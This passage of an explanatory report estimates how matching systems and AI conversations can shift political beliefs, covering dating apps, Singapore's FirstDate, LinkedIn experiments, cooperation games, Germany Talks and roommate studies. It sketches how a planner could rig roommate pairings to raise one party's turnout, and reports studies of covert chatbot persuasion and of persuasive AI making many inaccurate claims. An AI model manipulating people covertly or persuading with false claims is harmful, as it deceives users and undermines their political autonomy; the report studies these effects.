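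It would also help to know how often people join ordinary groups through suggestions. If 64% of joins to gardening groups come from suggestions too, the software doesn't favor extremist groups, although it still helps them grow. The figure for extremist groups depends on which groups Facebook's researchers counted as extremist, and it doesn't measure whether anyone's views changed after joining. People who join may well have agreed with the group already.

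### One match instead of a list

Some newer dating services name one person instead of offering a choice. Known, an American app, uses an AI that phones each new user and interviews them for about half an hour, as Song reports in *AI Dating App* (2026). The AI asks about work, religion and past relationships, and analyzes hesitations and laughter as well as the answers. When it finds a match, the two people can agree to meet for a fee of $15. The app then picks the day, time and restaurant, and lets them message each other only from the morning of the date.

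One user of Known in San Diego said that on an ordinary app she might have rejected her first match, though the two turned out to have a lot in common. They didn't meet again. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes a user in San Francisco who waited weeks for a match, found he wasn't her type and didn't want to pay to meet him. Known can therefore bring together people who might otherwise have rejected each other, but users can still decline to meet.

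Justin McLeod, who founded the dating app Hinge, has planned a similar service called Overtone. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) reported that Overtone would launch later in 2026 in a few places, using AI to make "highly curated introductions" without profiles to browse. It had raised $18 million, some of it from Match Group, which owns Hinge.

A service that names one person has more influence over who meets whom than one that shows a list, even if users can always refuse. Suppose a dating app is designed to get a liberal user to date a conservative. If it shows twenty profiles and half belong to conservatives, the user can pick one of the ten liberals. If it names a single conservative, the user has to accept or wait for the next match, who may also be conservative. The user's best protection is probably being able to switch to another app.

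### A state matchmaker

On September 29, 2026, Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, began testing FirstDate, a dating service for unmarried public officers. Participants log in with their national digital identity and fill in a questionnaire, which has more than 30 questions according to *How Singapore’s government-run dating service works* (Kai, 2026). They get at most one match per round. Matched participants see each other's profile, a compatibility score and a personal note, but no photograph, and have three days to accept. FirstDate shares their contact details only if both accept, according to *FirstDate dating pilot by GovTech raises age limit to 45* (Ang, 2026).

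FirstDate pairs people with the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which needs two sides and a ranking from each person. Suppose that Pat and Cam are on one side, Lee and Sam are on the other, and both Pat and Cam rank Lee first. The algorithm works like this:

1. Pat and Cam each propose to their first choice, so Lee gets two proposals and Sam gets none.
2. Lee keeps the proposal from the person higher on Lee's list, Cam, and rejects Pat.
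3. Pat proposes to the next person on Pat's list, Sam, who has no better offer and keeps it.
4. Nobody has anyone left to propose to, so the pairs are Cam with Lee and Pat with Sam.

The result is stable, meaning that no two people would both rather be with each other than with the partners they got. Pat, for example, would prefer Lee, but Lee prefers Cam. But stability is guaranteed only for the rankings that go into the algorithm. FirstDate's participants don't see the other candidates, so the service presumably has to work out the rankings from their answers. If it scored Pat slightly higher on Lee's list, Lee would keep Pat's proposal instead and Cam would end up with Sam. The algorithm would work exactly as before, and the result would still be stable under the rankings it was given.

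Nothing suggests that Singapore's government uses matchmaking to influence people's beliefs. It wants more marriages and births. In 1984 it set up an agency to help graduates find spouses, as Webb recounts in *Pushing for babies* (2006). FirstDate, its dating pilot for public officers, may also offer couples vouchers for activities, according to *GovTech launches dating pilot to match public officers* (Ang, 2026).

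It isn't clear how many people accept FirstDate's matches. Ang asked GovTech how many people had applied in the first round and how many had met, but had received no answer when the article came out in late October. Some participants complained online that their matches had ignored them. In a YouGov survey, about a third of Singaporean singles said they would be likely to use FirstDate if eligible, and 44% of Singaporeans supported state matchmaking (CNA, *About a third of Singaporean singles likely to use GovTech dating platform*, 2026). GovTech said in October that it hadn't decided whether to go beyond the pilot (CNA, *No decision made on expanding dating platform for Singapore public officers*, 2026).

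Tokyo's government launched an AI matchmaking app in September 2024. Digital Trends' *Tokyo lets AI play matchmaker* reports 265 resulting marriages, and SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026) gives a later count of at least 285. Some of these people might have married anyway. That matters if the aim is to raise the birth rate, but it matters less for influence over beliefs, because without the app they would have married somebody else.

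The next table compares these systems with the housing programs at Missouri State and Duke.

| System | What it picks | How people can refuse | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Facebook | A list of people or groups | Ignore the list | Suggestion |
| Known | One person, then the time and place | Decline to meet | Suggestion |
| FirstDate | One person per round at most | Let three days pass | Suggestion |
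| Missouri State housing | A roommate | Name someone else | Default |
| Duke first-year housing | A roommate | Ask for an exception | Compulsion |

Known and FirstDate count as suggestion because nothing happens unless both people say yes.

### Twenty million LinkedIn members

LinkedIn tested the effects of its suggestions in 2015 and 2019 by randomly giving members different versions of People You May Know. Some versions suggested more people who shared many contacts with the member, and others suggested more people who shared few. The 2015 experiment covered over 4 million members. The 2019 experiment covered over 16 million, who made about 2 billion new connections. Researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford published the results in 2022.

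They wanted to test an idea that the sociologist Mark Granovetter put forward in 1973. Granovetter argued that people often find jobs through weak ties, meaning acquaintances rather than close friends, because acquaintances know about openings that a person's own circle doesn't. The researchers measured the strength of a tie partly by how far two people's contacts overlapped:

strength = shared contacts / (Pat's contacts + Lee's contacts − shared contacts − 2)

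If Pat has 100 contacts, Lee has 80 and they share 10, the strength is 10/(100 + 80 − 2 − 10), or about 0.06. Subtracting 2 leaves Pat and Lee themselves out of the count. If they share 40, the strength is 40/138, or about 0.29.

Members chose which suggestions to follow, so comparing those who followed a suggestion with those who didn't would bring back the selection problem. The researchers instead compared everyone who got one version with everyone who got another. Suppose one version leads a group of members to form 200 more weak ties, and one more member then moves to a new contact's company. The estimated effect of a weak tie is 1/200, or 0.5%. The Sciences Po estimate of the effect of friendship used the same division. This estimate also relies on an assumption, in this case that the versions affected jobs only through the new ties. The researchers checked that the versions hadn't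 noticeably changed how much members posted, commented or sent messages.

The researchers counted a tie as leading to a job if a member joined a company where the contact had already worked at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. Ties were most likely to lead to a job when the member and the contact shared about ten other contacts. When the researchers measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties led to the most job moves. The chance that any single tie would lead to a job was a fraction of a percent.

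Without the random versions, the data would have wrongly suggested that strong ties help people change jobs more than weak ones do. Among ties in general, strong ones were more closely associated with job moves, as earlier studies of Facebook had also found. But people who share many contacts often work in the same field and would probably move between the same companies anyway.

The main result for a matching system is that small changes to a list of suggestions altered where some people worked. A new workplace brings new colleagues without the system introducing them. If those colleagues influence each other as assigned companions do, the list would also have affected what some members believed, but the study didn't measure beliefs. Its results apply mainly to members who looked at the suggestions, and these members were slightly younger and more likely to be looking for work.

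### An AI that rewired a game

Unlike LinkedIn's software, the AI that McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues built in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) was designed to change how people behaved. Its goal was to make them cooperate in a game played for real money, and it could only propose links between them.

Each game had 16 players in a network and lasted 15 rounds. In every round, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbors or with none. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbor and gave each neighbor 0.10. The group earned most if everyone cooperated, but each player earned more in any one round by defecting, which meant paying nothing and still collecting from neighbors who cooperated. After each round, the AI saw the whole network and everyone's last choice, and recommended links to add or cut, but players could refuse.

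The AI learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn a reward. In this case the reward depended on the group's earnings and the quality of the recommendations. Since learning takes far more games than people could play, McKee and colleagues trained the AI on simulated players. After the first round, a simulated player cooperated with probability

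1 / (1 + e^−s)

where

s = β₀ + β₁ × neighbors + β₂ × cooperating neighbors + β₃ × share of neighbors who cooperate + θ

A higher *s* means a higher chance of cooperating, and θ is the player's own inclination. The researchers fitted the β values and the chances of accepting each kind of recommendation to the behavior of real people in earlier groups. They trained 30 copies of the AI for up to 50 million simulated rounds each, and the copies learned similar strategies. They then tested one with 208 people in 13 groups and compared it with simpler planners.

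| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Recommends random changes | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separates defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained AI | 13 | 77.7% |

Groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. Cooperation in the top row rose only about eight points above that, so most of the 35-point difference between the top and bottom rows comes from preventing a collapse.

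The AI recommended a link between two cooperators almost every time it could, and almost always recommended cutting links between two defectors. It sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 per round in the last four. Cooperators ended up with many neighbors of both kinds, while defectors had a few neighbors, nearly all of whom cooperated.

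Cooperators had more neighbors to influence than defectors did. This is a real case of giving one side more contacts, which shifts a population's average opinion in some of the models. The number of links alone doesn't explain the result, though. McKee and colleagues tested a planner that produced about as many links but ignored what players had done, and cooperation fell. It fell even faster under a planner that connected as many people as possible.

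Money doesn't explain it either, since defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average throughout. The researchers suggest that players cared about fairness or wanted to do what their neighbors did. If the reason was conformity, the result is more relevant to opinions, which people usually aren't paid for.

McKee and colleagues also turned the AI's strategy into a simple rule. For example, the rule recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round, rising to 72.2% in the last. When tested on another 224 people, it raised cooperation about as well as the AI had. Once somebody had discovered such a strategy, an organization would not need an advanced AI to use it.

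### Bots that introduce the wrong people

An earlier study, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), used a similar game without a central planner. It put simple programs, or bots, into the network alongside 16 people. Each bot had one human neighbor and could see only what happened nearby. The costs and benefits of cooperating were the same as in the later study, but the games lasted 30 rounds. In every round, a bot offered its neighbor a chance to add or cut a link with another person. Each version of the bots played with eight groups.

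| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that introduced people to cooperators left groups no better off than having no bots. Defectors used the offers to connect to cooperators, who then paid for more neighbors and got nothing back from them. For the same number of cooperating neighbors, people were also less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbors in total.

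The AI that McKee and colleagues trained introduced defectors to cooperators too, but it succeeded, probably because it also cut links, which left defectors with few neighbors. Shirado and Christakis found something similar when they tested a single bot that adapted to its neighbors. The bot first offered people a chance to drop defectors, and offered them new links to cooperators only once all their neighbors were cooperating. It raised cooperation in groups of 16, even though more than half of its later offers were the same kind of introduction that had failed when used alone. A matching system may therefore need to choose when to introduce people as well as whom.

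Separating defectors from cooperators had opposite results in the two studies. Cooperation rose by 19 points when the bots did this, but fell by the end when McKee and colleagues tried their own version. The games differed in rules and length. Each test also had only eight to eleven groups, so some of the difference in results could be due to chance.

The bots raised cooperation even when Shirado and Christakis told players which neighbors were bots and which offers came from bots. Telling people that an algorithm is choosing their contacts may therefore do little to reduce its influence, at least when they like the choices.

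Both planners had advantages that a planner with political aims would lack. They saw every relevant choice as soon as players made it and could revise the network within minutes, whereas the economists who designed squadrons at the US Air Force Academy waited months to learn that their plan had failed. Players also knew almost nothing about each other except whether they had cooperated. Outside the laboratory, people would have other reasons to keep or drop a friend. The games lasted about half an hour, so we can't tell from them whether anyone became a more cooperative person.

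### Pairing political opponents in Germany

Germany Talks comes closer to a political matching system. The newspaper *Die Zeit* started it in 2017 to bring together people who disagree. Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023), in *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization*, studied the second round, in 2018, for which 19,141 people registered. They answered seven yes-or-no questions on subjects such as border controls and a tax on meat. An algorithm then searched within 20 kilometers of each person for the partner whose answers differed most from theirs. Each person got an e-mail about one partner. The organizers put the two in touch only if both accepted, and offered no second match otherwise.

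About 4,200 pairs met on the official day, roughly 44% of those the algorithm formed. Participants had signed up to meet a stranger who disagreed with them, so a system that suggested opponents to the general public would probably get a smaller share of pairs to meet.

The algorithm also had too few people with opposing views to pair. The researchers placed 83% of participants in a left-leaning camp and 17% in a right-leaning one. Even if every right-leaning person had met a left-leaning one, only 34% of participants would have met someone from the other camp. More than half of those matched got a partner who agreed with them on at least four of the seven questions.

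This shortage allowed the researchers to compare the two kinds of conversation. They looked only at people who had accepted before their partner did, and compared those whose partner then accepted with those whose partner didn't. Everyone in this comparison had agreed to meet, which matters because people who agree may be more open-minded than those who don't. The first person had no control over the partner's decision, but the introductory e-mail could affect it, so the researchers adjusted for what the e-mail contained. The next table shows the effects a week after the meetings, in standard deviations.

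| Outcome | Partner mostly agreed | Partner mostly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity of political views | +0.15 | No clear effect |
| Hostility toward people with other views | No clear effect | −0.27 |
| Belief that people are caring and trustworthy | No clear effect | +0.20 |

These figures include the 13% of accepted matches that never led to a meeting. Dividing by 0.87 gives the effect of meeting, about 0.17 standard deviations for extremity and 0.31 for hostility.

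People who met a political opponent came to like the other side better but didn't change their opinions. Pairs were more likely to discuss a question if they disagreed on it, so they hadn't avoided the subject. The meetings lasted 140 minutes on average, and 95% of participants found the atmosphere pleasant. The program's founders wanted to reduce polarization, but people who met someone they mostly agreed with moved further from the political center, whether or not they had enjoyed the conversation.

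Someone who wanted to make supporters more committed could deliberately pair them with like-minded people, which would be easier than pairing opponents because most people already prefer like-minded company. At Sciences Po, sharing a group mainly kept like-minded students from drifting apart. In Germany, a single conversation between like-minded people made their views more extreme.

The reduction in hostility seems to conflict with the results of Santoro and Broockman's video calls, in which discussing disagreements didn't make Americans feel warmer toward the other party. But the German participants met in person, talked for much longer and could change the subject. Fang and colleagues found that the benefits depended more on whether people had liked their partner than on how the political discussion went. They also cite Blattner and Koenen, who studied the 2021 round using a different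 method and again found less hostility but no change in political views. That round took place by video, so meeting in person doesn't seem to be essential.

Participants were not typical of Germans. Two thirds had a university degree, 69% placed themselves left of center, and only 7% favored the far-right AfD. The program's international version has matched more than 90,000 pairs in over 100 countries, but it still depends on volunteers.

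A system can also choose what people learn about each other. *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* (2021) describes an experiment in which the sociologist Chris Bail paired people with opposing views and hid some of their political and demographic traits. A week later, participants were less hostile to the other side and held more moderate views. If people judge an argument more fairly when they don't know who made it, a matching system could influence opinions more by hiding part of a profile than by finding a better match.

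### Beliefs months later

Germany Talks and Bail's experiment both measured attitudes after a week, which is too soon to know whether any change lasted. The effects of Norway's mixed squads and of the friendlier conversations that Santoro and Broockman arranged had mostly worn off within six months. Nearly all the effects in Kim, Seckin and colleagues' *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had gone by the time of a second survey. But their participants talked with chatbots, whereas people may remain friends with a human partner long after the first conversation.

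The research lacks an experiment that randomly varied an algorithm's introductions and measured people's beliefs some months later. LinkedIn varied the introductions but tracked only jobs. The cooperation games also varied them, but ended within an hour. At Sciences Po and in the Norwegian army, researchers measured attitudes months later, but the institutions had placed people together without letting them refuse.

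Refusal makes such an experiment much harder, because it dilutes the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly

16 / d²

people in each of two groups. If everyone accepts a match and the match moves their opinions by 0.1 SD, 1,600 people per group are enough. If only one person in ten accepts, the average effect falls to 0.01 SD and each group needs 160,000 people. A university can't run an experiment that large, but a social network can. The smallest group in LinkedIn's 2019 experiment had more than 880,000 members.

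## How large a shift in beliefs do the estimates allow?

Assigned companions change some outcomes much more than others. The table gives the main estimates in standard deviations of each outcome. The figures for Sciences Po, Florida State and the Norwegian army were converted from points or percentages.

| Outcome | Dose | Effect on one person | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, Dartmouth | A top-quarter roommate for a year | +0.11 SD | Roommates' grades no longer alike by senior year |
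| Men's grades, Midwestern university | A roommate who drank in high school | −0.6 SD | Still there in the second year |
| Left-right position, Sciences Po | One week in a group of 16 | 0.05 SD | Similar a year later, but imprecise |
| Voting, Florida State | A roommate who votes instead of one who doesn't | 0.10 SD | Still there after two years, not clear after four |
| White students' implicit prejudice, Cape Town | A roommate of another race for a year | −0.6 SD | No measurement after the first year |
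| Men's support for mixed teams, Norwegian army | Eight weeks in a mixed squad | +0.3 SD | Gone six months later |
| Hostility to people with other views, Germany | One conversation with an opponent | −0.27 SD | No measurement after the first week |

People's general political positions moved least. Their attitudes toward a particular group moved more, perhaps because a roommate from that group is direct evidence about it. An AI that targeted one narrow attitude might therefore shift it several times more than the bound below, which is for a person's position between left and right.

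### The effect of one placement

The strength of a peer effect combines two things, whether a relationship forms and what it then does. Separating them gives

shift = p × r × D

Here *p* is the chance that a placement creates a relationship that wouldn't otherwise exist, *r* is the share of the difference in views that one person closes because of the relationship, and *D* is the difference between the chosen companion's position and the usual companion's.

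At Sciences Po, *p* was 0.165, and each new friendship narrowed the gap between two students by an estimated 0.96 points on the ten-point scale. If both friends move equally, each moves 0.48 points. The average gap before university was 2.19 points, so *r* is 0.48 / 2.19, or about 0.22. People usually befriend those who resemble them, so the student's own starting position can stand in for the usual companion's. Then

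0.165 × 0.22 × 2.19 ≈ 0.08 points per placement

Algan and colleagues report that the standard deviation of students' positions was 1.71 points. A placement therefore moved a student by about 0.05 SD, and a friendship by about 0.28 SD. (The 0.11 SD that the study gives for a shared group is larger because it counts both students' movement and uses the SD of the gap between them.)

The formula assumes that a companion whose views are twice as far away has twice the effect. The Sciences Po results don't support this. Among pairs who started at least two points apart, sharing a group narrowed the gap by 0.08 points, or 0.04 points per student, and this could be chance. The safest estimate of the effect of a companion who really disagrees is therefore about 0.02 SD.

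### The effect on voting

At Florida State in 2018, roommates did the same thing on election day about 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict. About half of the university's students voted that year. If half of all students vote, two unconnected students will agree half the time, because both vote in a quarter of pairs and neither votes in another quarter. With a correlation of ρ between roommates, they agree with probability

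½ + ρ/2

An excess of 5 points means ρ is 0.10. Each roommate can influence the other, so about half of ρ, 0.05, comes from influence in each direction. Having a roommate who votes instead of one who doesn't would then raise a student's chance of voting by about 5 points.

The Florida figure may be too large for the effect of one roommate. Bell, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Which Colleges Increase Voting Rates?*, compared similar students at different colleges, using voting records for millions of people who had taken the SAT. They found that colleges' effects on voting varied with a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points. If the Florida figure is right, one roommate matters about as much as attending a college that is one standard deviation better at getting its students to vote, even though a college's effect includes that of all its teachers, campaigns and other students. The Florida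 figure comes from only 225 pairs, so the true effect could easily be half as large.

Even so, turnout gives a planner an opening that opinions don't. Suppose a campus has 2,000 students in double rooms, split evenly between two parties, and half of each side would normally vote. A housing program that favors one party could do the following:

- put that party's voters in rooms together
- put the other party's nonvoters in rooms together
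- pair each of the favored party's nonvoters with one of the other party's voters.

Every supporter of the favored party now has a roommate who votes, and no opponent has one. With random rooms, half of each side would have a roommate who votes. If having such a roommate raises a person's chance of voting by 5 points, turnout rises by 2.5 points on one side and falls by 2.5 on the other, and a tie at 500 votes each becomes 525 to 475. Total turnout and everyone's opinions stay the same. The calculation assumes that the program can tell who will vote, and that a roommate who stays home discourages voting as much as one who votes encourages it. The Florida study couldn't test the second assumption.

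### What repetition adds

A matching system could supply a new companion every year. Suppose that each year's placement moves a person by *e*, and that a share *d* of the accumulated shift survives from one year to the next. The total is

e + e × d + e × d² + … = e / (1 − d)

If half of the accumulated effect survives from each year to the next, the total can never exceed twice the yearly effect, and if four fifths survives, the limit is five times. The next table shows the total for a yearly effect of 0.05 SD.

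| Years of placements | Half survives (d = 0.5) | Four fifths survives (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 2 | 0.08 SD | 0.09 SD |
| 4 | 0.09 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 10 | 0.10 SD | 0.22 SD |
| No end | 0.10 SD | 0.25 SD |

Persistence therefore matters more than the number of placements, but nobody knows it well. In the Norwegian army, *d* was close to zero after only six months. When Algan and colleagues surveyed the Sciences Po students again in June 2015, the effects of sharing a group and of friendship were about as large as before, which would put *d* near 1. But the second survey had fewer than a third as many pairs, so the estimate is rough. Many of the friendships had probably also lasted, in which case the students were still influencing each other.

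The limit also assumes that the companions' views stay equally far ahead of the student's. If they don't, each year's effect shrinks as the student's views approach theirs. With an initial effect of 0.10 SD a year, four fifths of which survives each year, the formula gives a limit of 0.50 SD. If every companion instead stands 1.28 SD from where the student began (the average gap at Sciences Po), the limit is about 0.38 SD. To go further, the system would have to find more extreme companions, whom the student is less likely to befriend.

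### Could the bound be too low?

One companion is only a fraction of a person's company. A Sciences Po student had about 15 groupmates, and if each could move the student by 0.08 points, then 15 on the same side could move them by 1.2 points, or 0.7 SD. But the results from Sciences Po contradict this multiplication. An effect of 0.08 points means that each groupmate pulls a student 3.6% of the way toward their own position. If all these pulls added up, two groupmates would also come closer because the same 14 other people were pulling on both of them. The gap between them would shrink by

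16 × 3.6% ≈ 58%

It actually shrank by about 7%. The simplest explanation that fits is that each student moved 7% of the way toward the average of the whole group. A system that filled the group with people 1 SD to a student's left would then move the student 0.07 SD, only slightly more than the 0.05 SD for a single placement. This explanation would also mean that a single friend has much less effect than 0.48 points, because other friends in the group caused part of that shift. If friends are the only influence and their effects add up evenly, each friend moves a student by only about 0.06 points.

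Those groups lasted a week, but a system that controlled rooms, classes and workplaces could determine who surrounds a person for years. The best available guide to the effect of such long exposure is the study of Americans who moved to another state, which attributed about 37% of the difference in turnout to location. At that rate, someone whose surroundings all shifted by 1.35 SD would move by 0.5 SD. But the 37% includes much that a matching system doesn't control, and the calculation extrapolates far beyond the study's data, because states differ by far less than 1.35 SD of individual opinion.

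An AI could also look for pairs in which influence is unusually strong. Suppose the effects of possible companions have a mean of 0.05 SD and a standard deviation of 0.05 SD. The best of 20 candidates would typically have an effect of about 0.14 SD. An AI whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects would typically choose a companion with an effect of about 0.10 SD, double the average. Nobody has measured how widely the effects vary or how well an AI could forecast them, so this doubling is a guess, and a generous one given what happened to the Air Force Academy's designed squadrons.

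Some evidence suggests that friendship narrows political gaps more in some pairs than in others, and an AI could use this when choosing whom to match. Algan and colleagues found that friendship narrowed the gap by 1.4 points in pairs of a man and a woman, and by 0.62 points in same-gender pairs. Housing offices usually pair people of the same gender, so this difference would be more useful to a dating service or for a seating plan.

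### Could it be too high?

Most of the people in these studies were about 18 and had just left home, and those at Sciences Po were unusually interested in politics. A 45-year-old with a family and long-standing friends would probably respond less to a new colleague, but there is little evidence from random assignment about people that age.

Published estimates also tend to be too large, because a study that finds an effect is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. If we used the 0.09 points from an earlier draft of the Sciences Po study, the yearly effect would be under 0.03 SD. *Neither influence nor selection* and David Nickerson's study of roommates found little or no influence on politics.

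Friendship also explains little of the overall convergence in political positions at Sciences Po. Between August 2013 and March 2014, the average gap between two students shrank by 0.27 points. The most common positions before university were 4 and 7, on the moderate left and right, but by March most students were at 5 or 6. Algan and colleagues calculated that direct friendships could account for about 6% of the narrowing, since fewer than 2% of pairs were friends. Friends of friends may have added something, but the rest presumably came from classes, the news and growing up, none of which depends much on which students share a group.

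### Low, middle and high cases

The next table applies these figures to one person whom a system has targeted. The last column shows the chance that someone who started out exactly neutral would take the intended side, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve.

| Case for one target | Assumptions | Shift | Chance of taking the wanted side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One politically distant companion for a year | 0.02 SD | 51% |
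| Middle | A new companion each year for four years; the AI doubles the average effect by choosing well; half survives each year | 0.19 SD | 57% |
| High | The same yearly effect without end; four fifths survives; companions keep moving ahead | 0.50 SD | 69% |

The high case happens to match the figure from people who changed states, but both rest on generous assumptions. Individuals can change their beliefs much more than in the high case, as some of the women at Bennington did, although they or their families had chosen the college.

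The low estimate for the net shift in a population's beliefs is zero, because equal moves in opposite directions cancel out. To produce a net shift, a planner needs one side to move more than the other. This may happen, since conservatives seemed to respond most in the roommate study by Strother and colleagues.

| Case for a population | Assumptions | Shift of the average | Share taking the wanted side, from 50% |
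|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Everyone responds equally | 0 | 50% |
| Middle | One side moves 0.06 SD a year and the other 0.04; half survives; four years | 0.02 SD | Just under 51% |
| High | One side moves 0.10 SD a year and the other 0.05; four fifths survives; no end | 0.12 SD | 55% |

In the middle case, half the population moves 0.06 SD one way and the other half 0.04 SD the opposite way, so the average moves 0.01 SD a year. Giving supporters more contacts than their opponents could have a similar effect, as in the network where one person met everyone, but only if people with more contacts don't become easier to sway.

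All the cases assume that people must accept their matches. If only one person in ten does, and those who accept respond like everyone else, the high case for a population falls from 5 points to about half a point. A planner who needs only some of the voters can do better. Suppose 5% of an electorate is undecided, and the system gives each of them the middle case for one target. About 7 in 100 of them would change sides, which is about 0.4% of the electorate. Their companions would shift the other way, but this wouldn't matter to the planner if the companions are firm supporters or vote in another district.

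### What a conversation with an AI does

The AI could instead do the persuading itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with language models that argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would have moved people 15.9 points overall, and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

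The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with checkable claims, but those claims also became less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% were wrong, compared with 16% on average. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than one point, so a talking AI needs to know little about the people it persuades, while a matching system depends entirely on that knowledge.

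In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested conversations with AI about real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Brief chats moved voters in all three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary campaign.

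AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behavior most. A large effect on opinions is therefore a poor guide to the effect on behavior such as turnout, and the same could be true of the effects roommates have on each other.

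Humans are less persuasive than AI in the same setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people who tried to persuade strangers by text. Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, while AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The advantage seems to come from speed. AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, debaters who had trained against it were equally persuasive.

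However, a roommate may have more influence than a stranger on a text platform. According to the study, AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, and messages between friends can be unusually effective. A roommate also has months to make the case, and influences people by example as well as by argument.

### How quickly it fades

Much of the effect of an AI conversation disappears within weeks. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* gives a similar figure, about a third after more than a month.

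The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with expert humans, in which Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. In the same project, AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect when participants got another opportunity to donate four and a half months later.

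These human persuaders talked with each person for about 15 minutes and had no further contact with them. At Sciences Po, contact could continue after the group week, which may be why its effect was still present six months later and perhaps a year after that.

### Persuasion outside a survey

People who take part in these experiments get paid to listen, but in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.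 Others had an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, and the hidden persuasion would have changed it by about 1 point.

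The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it come up, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. But lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.07 SD. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This gives reason to doubt that the effects of repeated exposure add up, whether it comes from chatbots or roommates.

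Participants also rated the persuasive version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

The tenfold gap between the two results is no reason to divide the peer effects by ten as well. Researchers measured those effects in dormitories and on campuses, where students were living their ordinary lives and were free to avoid politics or each other, so the estimates already account for students who never discussed politics together.

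### Matching and talking compared

For size, a conversation wins at first. An open conversation with an AI moved views by 0.36 SD, about seven times as much as a placement at Sciences Po and somewhat more than the most generous estimate for a whole friendship. But if the 0.36 SD fades as quickly as the effect in the British follow-up, about 14% of it is left after five to ten months:

0.36 × 0.14 ≈ 0.05 SD

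This is the same as the effect of one placement after six months. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different countries and different questions, one about a single policy and the other about a whole political position. Still, it suggests that a conversation's large lead over a placement may not last a year.

A talking AI has a clear advantage over a matching AI in shifting a population's average belief, because it can push everyone in the same direction. A student whose roommate pulls them to the left also pulls the roommate to the right, but a chatbot doesn't become more conservative by arguing with conservatives. Even the hidden persuasion, at 0.034 SD, shifted the average more than the middle case for matching. The high case for matching is larger, but it requires compulsory assignment, lasting effects and one side that yields twice as easily as the other.

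An AI also doesn't need a wage, whereas professional fundraisers in the British experiments earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation about politics cost about £33 in basic pay. But somebody still has to get people to talk with the AI about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026. If only 14% of a population ever had an openly persuasive conversation, the average effect across that population would start at 0.05 SD and then fade.

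Students have to live with somebody, so a housing office does not have to compete for their attention. Once the office has the software and the data, one choice of roommate costs it about as much as another, and it does not pay the roommates. Suitable roommates are scarce, however, because a persuasive student can share a room with only one or two others, whereas one chatbot can talk with a million users at once.

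### Would the two effects add up?

No experiment has combined assigned companions with a persuasive AI. If the two work independently, their effects should add. A person who still held a 0.05 SD shift from a conversation with the AI and gained another 0.05 SD from assigned companions would have moved 0.10 SD in total.

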